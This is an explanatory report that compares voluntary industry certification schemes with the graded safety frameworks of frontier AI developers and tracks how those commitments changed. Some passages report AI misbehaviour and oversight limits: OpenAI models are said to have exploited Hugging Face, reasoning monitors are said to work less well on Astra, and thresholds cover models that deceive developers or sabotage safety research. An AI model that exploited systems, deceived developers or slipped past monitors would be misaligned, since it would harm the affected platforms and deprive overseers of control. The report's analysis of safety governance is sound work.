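Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator took its severest actions, such as cutting off utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over.

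The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But a flat fee would do little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and randomly assigning auditors wouldn't help much unless the fee covered the tests.

In most voluntary schemes, the applicant hires the assessor, which is the weakness the experiment removed. These schemes also lack a regulator that can cut off a firm's electricity. Their harshest penalty is usually withdrawing the label, so an honest audit should influence a firm only as much as the firm values the label.

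### Responsible Care without penalties

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices and called for continuing cuts in pollution without specifying their size. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

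In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with and then improved no faster than non-members.

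In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This method relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection more directly. If local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant pushes the whole company to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar non-members should come closer to the effect of membership itself, as long as cleaner methods don't spread from one plant to the other.

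Data on 2,735 plants up to 2001 show no reduction in pollution per employee. In a few versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. Estimates for the same period suggest that members did have fewer accidents, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The difference might arise because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its pollution.

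Comparisons with non-members can also miss benefits that reach members and non-members alike. EPA (2016) makes this point about the threat of regulation, which affects both groups. The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which would have helped the environment by pressing those companies to improve.

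### Adding outside auditors

The association announced a stricter programme in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors now visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies must renew the certificate every three years.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that third-party certification had no detectable effect on members' emissions, though they had expected a reduction. The published version (2019) reached the same result with data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents either.

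One likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not how much it emits. Another is that a company that passes the audit faces no penalty for high emissions. Government rules probably also left less for certification to change. Vidovic and colleagues report that these rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

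The association still publishes results without a comparison group, so its figures don't show what outside audits changed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo these audits. Members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% as more facilities reported them.

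King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, which probably made cooperation easier, but its members also knew that a bad report could close a plant.

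### Why ISO 14001 looks better

ISO 14001 is a single-level international standard for environmental management systems. It requires a company to have a system for managing its environmental effects but sets no limit on emissions. The company hires outside auditors to check that the system exists and works. The association modelled the new Responsible Care certificate on ISO 14001, and that certificate also requires a management system without limiting emissions.

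The evidence for ISO 14001 is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues single out Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic studies. Using different methods, both found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Russo (2009) found that emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified. However, King and colleagues (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions. Flowers and colleagues describe the evidence on voluntary environmental programmes as mixed, citing a 2020 meta-analysis among other work.

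Selection may partly explain why nearly the same kind of audit appeared to work for ISO 14001 but not for Responsible Care. Facilities chose to seek ISO 14001, and the managers of those that did may have been about to cut pollution anyway. Responsible Care imposed certification on every member at once, including companies that didn't want it, so it is the better test of what an audit does to a reluctant firm.

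Certified management systems do seem able to help a firm that wants to improve. The workplace-safety certificate that Viswanathan and colleagues found to reduce injuries is for such a system.

### Early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electricity companies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. The industry created it to head off climate legislation, and it had no penalties for companies that joined and did nothing.

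Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 large utilities. Early joiners, which signed at the official ceremony in March 1995, cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity more than non-members did. Companies that signed later did no better than non-members, and neither did participants as a whole.

Early joiners faced more political pressure, depended more on regulators and were better known to the public. They had also invested more in pollution controls before they joined. The researchers tried to allow for these differences, but some of the early joiners' progress may have begun before they joined. Late joiners had less to lose by doing nothing. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had already pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so a company joining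 after that could expect the programme to look successful without its help.

The comparison between early and late joiners rests on few late joiners. Only 18 of the 124 agreements came after the ceremony, though one agreement could cover several companies, so the study could have missed a modest improvement among late joiners. If the 132 utilities had a similar mix, the early joiners' progress may also have been fairly small, because such a small group of late joiners would be unlikely to hide large progress in the overall result.

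### Would a lenient scheme do more good in total?

A lenient scheme can cut more pollution in total than a strict one, because strict checks cost money and put firms off. Suppose a lenient scheme would attract 100 firms and lead each to cut pollution by 2 units, while a strict one would attract 30 firms and lead each to cut it by 5. The lenient scheme would cut pollution by 200 units in total, and the strict one by 150.

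The argument for lenient schemes assumes that each firm does at least a little. For pollution under Responsible Care, the best estimate of that contribution is zero or worse, so adding members wouldn't help. The Climate Challenge's late joiners brought no measurable extra reduction in emissions. The argument is stronger where the entry requirement is specific and many firms don't yet meet it, as seems to have been true of Singapore's ban on universal default passwords.

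There is much less evidence on how many firms strict checks drive away. The stricter BBBOnline privacy seal stayed small. In Gujarat, about 70% of factories submitted audits under the new system, compared with 74% under the old one in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the law required those audits, and the researchers' fund paid for the strict ones, so a voluntary scheme that charged its members could lose many more firms. The Responsible Care studies measure emissions and accidents, not how many companies left to avoid the audits.

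Even when strict checking is worth the money, firms may not volunteer for it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reform costs $1,300 per factory and yields $7,300 in benefits, mostly better health for people living nearby. A factory owner who compares only the factory's own costs and gains could reasonably refuse.

A lenient scheme can also do harm that measuring its members' improvements would miss. King and Lenox point out that membership can act as a smoke screen, because it makes careful and careless companies look alike and gives a careless one something to show a court after an accident. If a programme with no effect also persuades legislators to delay a law, as the Climate Challenge's founders hoped theirs would, the harm includes the loss of whatever the law would have achieved.

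### What carries over to tiers

Tiers might ease the trade-off between strictness and participation. A scheme can offer a cheap certificate with light checks and a more expensive one with thorough checks, as Cyber Essentials does. Firms that would refuse the thorough checks can still join, and customers who need proof can ask for the more expensive certificate. None of the studies here tests whether this works, and it would fail if customers treated the two certificates as equal.

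LEED is the only tiered scheme that researchers have compared directly with the Climate Challenge. Flowers and colleagues note that later LEED buildings reached higher levels, whereas utilities that joined the Climate Challenge late did less than early joiners. They argue that firms keep improving only when a scheme rewards them for standing out. A developer could aim for Platinum, but the Climate Challenge offered late joiners no higher grade for cutting emissions further. The rise in LEED levels could have other causes, such as cheaper technology, so the contrast is weak evidence that tiers made the difference.

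In Gujarat, the regulator treated factories just over the limit almost as leniently as compliant ones and heavily penalized those far above it. Factories improved only where the penalties were steep. Tiered certificates probably work in a similar way. If a firm loses little by dropping from Gold to Silver, a more honest audit of its Gold rating won't give it much reason to improve.

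## What graded safety commitments have frontier AI developers made?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most advanced AI models, have each promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Their policies have levels, but a model can reach a higher danger level without anyone wanting it to, whereas a building owner chooses to aim for LEED Gold. The companies do choose where each level starts and what they must do when a model reaches it, and all three have rewritten those rules.

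### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. A typical one has four steps:

1. The developer names a risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that is meant to trigger stronger safeguards.
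3. It tests its models for that ability.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards or holds the model back until they are ready.

Anthropic published the first graded safety policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. OpenAI (2023) followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including these three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carry no penalties. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

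*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares 12 companies' policies. All 12 policies cover who is accountable and how the company can change the policy, but only 8 give conditions for halting development.

### The three frameworks in late 2026

| Company | Framework | Thresholds | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Four descriptions, with no grades | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
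| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research and misaligned AI |

Anthropic grades its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Its ASL-3 protections include programs that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses ASLs for safeguards already in place, but no longer lists controls for future levels because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. For each threshold, the policy now gives Anthropic's own plan and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry.

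Anthropic's own plans can differ a lot from its recommendations for the industry. One threshold covers a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security close to SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, but it doesn't promise to reach that standard on its own.

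OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The latest version adds Tracked Capability Levels for some risks. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a tougher security standard, but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

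### From a test result to a release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached High at most.

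Before OpenAI had a firm result, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection against theft of the model, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described larger changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Automated monitors now had to check all of Astra's work with tools. If they flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being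 monitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by September 1, more testing had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3. Paying ChatGPT users were to get it over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported that the released version was limited to defensive security work and that OpenAI planned to open more advanced functions in stages through a programme for defenders.

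The threshold seems to have led OpenAI to slow down, at considerable cost, but it wasn't the only reason. The company says it was also reacting to an incident in which other OpenAI models had exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Reaching the top level also didn't keep Astra from customers for long. The first release came 27 days after the first warning. The framework allows release at this level if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself judged that they were. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research did some of the testing, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes their alignment evaluations.

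As a safeguard, some of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. InfoQ reports that, according to the system card, this kind of monitoring is substantially less effective on Astra.

### A duty, not an award

A Critical rating means that Astra was more dangerous than OpenAI's earlier models and that OpenAI therefore had to do more, not that OpenAI was more careful with it. A Gold plaque, by contrast, suggests that a building's owner did more than the owner of a Silver building.

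Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 60 on a test of dangerous skills. One company's model scores 70 and another's scores 50. Only the first company must add safeguards, but the scores don't show which company is more careful or which product is safer, since the safety of the first product depends on how well its safeguards work. Counting models at high levels, as USGBC counts Gold buildings, would therefore measure how many models have dangerous skills rather than how much effort companies put into safety.

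Developers' incentive to misreport is also the reverse of a LEED owner's. An owner with 38 points wants to claim one more, while a developer whose model is close to a capability threshold saves money by finding that it falls short. The closest comparison in the evidence so far is the pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. If developers behaved the same way, their results would cluster just below capability thresholds.

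A low result may mean that the model lacks the dangerous skill, for example because the developer removed weapons research from its training data, or it may come from weak testing. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

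Developers may also benefit from a high rating, because customers can infer from it that a model is powerful. Security companies, for example, may want the model that finds the most flaws. It is unclear how much this benefit offsets the cost of the safeguards.

A company can also apply a higher level of protection before it has to. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them.

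### What the companies do choose

Each company decides how strict its thresholds are. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration looks likely. If more computing power and better methods normally bring a 9-fold gain in a year, doubling the speed means two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

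Small changes in such a definition can matter. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools but stayed at its usual speed with them, AI would have doubled the speed. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the overall speed wouldn't have risen and the trend might continue.

Companies also choose how strong their safeguards must be and how much proof they need that those safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and that, without one, the framework isn't much of a commitment.

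Outside testing is the third big choice. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its regular Risk Reports only in certain cases, mainly when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that outside researchers couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, must approve the choice. That is better protection than a TRUSTe client had, though Anthropic still proposes its own reviewers.

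In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

In the essay, Amodei expects good practices to spread through a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This kind of signalling could make a tiered scheme work, but the evidence is one executive's account.

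OpenAI's High, Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels have different definitions, so a customer can't use them to rank the companies. Harbaugh and colleagues suggested resolving confusion among labels by having a single certifier issue ranked ones, but here each company writes its own.

### Promises that the companies dropped or loosened

Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The third version still sets out the company's own plans, but it turns the strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem: if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

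Anthropic could have made this reasonable argument in 2023, when it made the promise. The blogger Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. It allows Anthropic to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high if it can justify doing so, partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose. The board and the trust must approve such a decision.

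Anthropic made some of its smaller changes just as a rule began to constrain it. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of quality. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk.

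Both explanations may be right. A company that has never tested a rule will discover problems when it first has to follow it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is fixing such problems or lowering a requirement it was about to miss.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi found this unconvincing because OpenAI's original top threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

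In the same revision, OpenAI said it would consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. But the 2023 framework applied that limit to the risk remaining after safeguards, so it already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below.

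### Promises that depend on rivals

Under its revised framework, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind (2025) had made a similar reservation that February, when version 2.0 of its framework took effect, writing that following its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

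Anthropic's conditions work in the other direction. It promises to do more in certain circumstances, all involving models past the automated research threshold except the last:

- If it has a clear lead over all competitors, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will match their overall level of safety, and delay if it has to.
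- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two conditions require strong evidence about rivals' unreleased models or safety work, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Neither condition applies when three companies are closely matched and one is careless, which is when competition is likely to put the most pressure on safety.

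On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the new policy's automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't reached the threshold. The policy requires Anthropic to seek outside review of models that cross the threshold, so it isn't clear that a finding based on expected progress triggers that duty by itself.

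On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's policy allows it to pause even when no condition requires it, and Amodei's essay describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. If the pause was voluntary, it is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its rules require, but it doesn't show that the rules forced the company to pause.

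### Promises that became stricter

Some revisions added commitments. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, and in 2026 it began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal, to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards, nearly three months early. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic can change them.

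Google DeepMind has widened the list of risks in its safety framework. The first version, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0 added models that deceive their developers. Version 3.0 sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). Sharper definitions can be narrower, so an outsider would have to compare the old and new wording to know whether a particular threshold became easier or harder to reach.

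OpenAI now thinks developers should have to document the safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers initial guidelines, and the company is still working on a framework to codify them.

### What is still voluntary

Laws in California, New York and the EU now build on the companies' frameworks, so publishing one is no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027.

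Neither state tells a developer where to set its thresholds or how strong its safeguards must be. A company that breaks its own published rule can be fined, but one that first weakens the rule and explains why has generally complied. These laws make promises more reliable, but they could also make companies more careful about what they promise.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories must define risk tiers, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators.

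The code has already affected which risks OpenAI covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework a year earlier. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary framework while its legal duties stay the same.

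The US federal government's role is less clear. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Developers may still be free to refuse early testing, but the June export controls give them reason to consider how the government might respond.

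## Have AI developers gone beyond the minimum?

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised and documented more than most other AI developers, but outside raters give even these two low marks. Few companies have improved since late 2025, and four of the largest have weakened their promises to pause. There is no agreed minimum, so the evidence can't show whether companies cluster at it, but it does suggest that they make easy promises far more often than burdensome ones.

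### Four ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave none of the nine companies it graded more than a C+ overall. It covers six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence to assign letter grades, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count.

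The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose, which it can't verify, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A few indicators also have little to do with how safe a company is. Companies get credit on one for answering the survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

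Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 AI safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They looked only at the published frameworks, and gave a firm promise more credit than a phrase such as "may consider". Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

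Companies get credit in these scores for making a promise, regardless of its quality. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its policy before it dropped its pause promise in February 2026.

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had kept them. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, Apple satisfied 4, and the average was 53%. A "no" may mean only that a company kept its work private.

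The watchdog site AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven developers as of July 2025. It gave nearly half of the total weight to risk assessment and to preventing models from scheming against their developers.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, evidence to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 27% | 80% |
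| OpenAI | C | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | C | 20% | 21% | 77% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 5% | 67% |
| Microsoft | | 18% | 3% | 73% |
| xAI | F | 16% | 3% | |
| Cohere | | 8% | | 43% |
| DeepSeek | F | | 1% | |

Anthropic ranks first or second in all four ratings. Other companies' results depend heavily on the criteria used. Microsoft satisfied 73% of the White House indicators, several of which a company can meet by publishing something or belonging to a forum, but AI Lab Watch gave it 3%.

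Good marks for policies don't guarantee a safe product. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI held up in its tests, while those on models from Google and xAI were cheap to break. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same overall grade in the index, so a customer relying on the grades would have missed that difference. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave when they act on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst.

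### Have the grades risen?

Some companies have improved since the institute's first index in 2024. In that index, according to IEEE Spectrum as quoted in the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got D+ or lower. By July 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, and Meta had a D+.

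Most of that rise came before the December 2025 edition, when, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the best companies were pulling further ahead. Since then only Meta's grade has gone up, making it the only laggard to have partly caught up. The grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same.

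Changes to the index may explain part of the fall. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition.

SaferAI's ratings are no better for tracking companies over time, because its 2024 edition also counted research papers and other documents. But Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks, and both had become vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind defined one threshold for automated AI research as a substantial speed-up, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. In version 3.0, the threshold is only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function".

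Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public text while doing more internally. But xAI didn't explain the changes, so outsiders have no good reason to assume it is doing more internally.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Even if each increase seems reasonable on its own, the increases can compound. If each new model is 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the fifth will be 61% riskier than the model that started the sequence.

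### What companies copy

AI developers' safety policies have come to resemble each other. In METR's comparison of 12 policies, all describe safeguards for released models, 11 cover protection against theft, and 9 set capability thresholds. Only 7 commit to testing that draws out a model's full ability, which takes more work and is more likely to produce a finding that is expensive to act on.

Even the vocabulary has spread among developers. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds" and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the top two labels match OpenAI's. G42 and Anthropic use nearly the same words to promise that they will seek outside advice on their "capability and safeguards assessments".

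These companies may have adopted similar practices by copying a shared template instead of each other. Every signatory to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, and METR's *Published company policies* offers developers example drafts. If the companies had been copying each other's strictest promises, they would score much better than they do.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing promise on each criterion would score 51%, which is 1.5 times Anthropic's score and almost three times the median. On governance, such as who can stop a release and who audits the decision, the combined framework scored 75%, while the best single company scored 49%. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk officers and audit departments for decades, so most developers could promise more on governance if they wanted to. On risk analysis, the combined framework scored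 only 28%. Companies may be scoring badly on it because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

Companies outside the five leading developers made the best promises on 24 of the 65 criteria. NVIDIA, for example, promises regular safety drills. But a company with weaker models can make bold promises more easily, because it is less likely to have to carry them out soon.

### Late frameworks and missing ones

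Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024. The other nine companies in METR's comparison published theirs afterwards, some only just in time for the February 2025 deadline. Cohere's framework dates from that month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and so does xAI's first version. The public deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act when the example of the first three had not.

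Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 8 of the 20 had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. Stelling and colleagues name only six. Both lists include Mistral and Z.ai, which still had not published one in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The main consequence for them seems to have been a bad grade.

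All 12 frameworks existed before California's law took effect in January 2026, so the law could have prompted a company's first framework only if the company expected it. Legal deadlines seem to have prompted revisions, however. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, a month before California's law took effect.

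Companies that signed the White House commitments earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge likewise cut emissions more than late ones. In both cases, the more likely explanation is that different kinds of companies joined early and late. The first White House signatories included the developers of the most advanced models, which the commitments were written for. Some later signatories barely develop models, so they had to do little to keep a promise to protect models from theft.

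### Promises missed or disputed

The clearest case is xAI, which had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the numerical thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published a month after the release, no longer contained those thresholds.

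OpenAI's cases are harder to judge. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only when the model can also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune also reported that OpenAI had applied other protections, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions.

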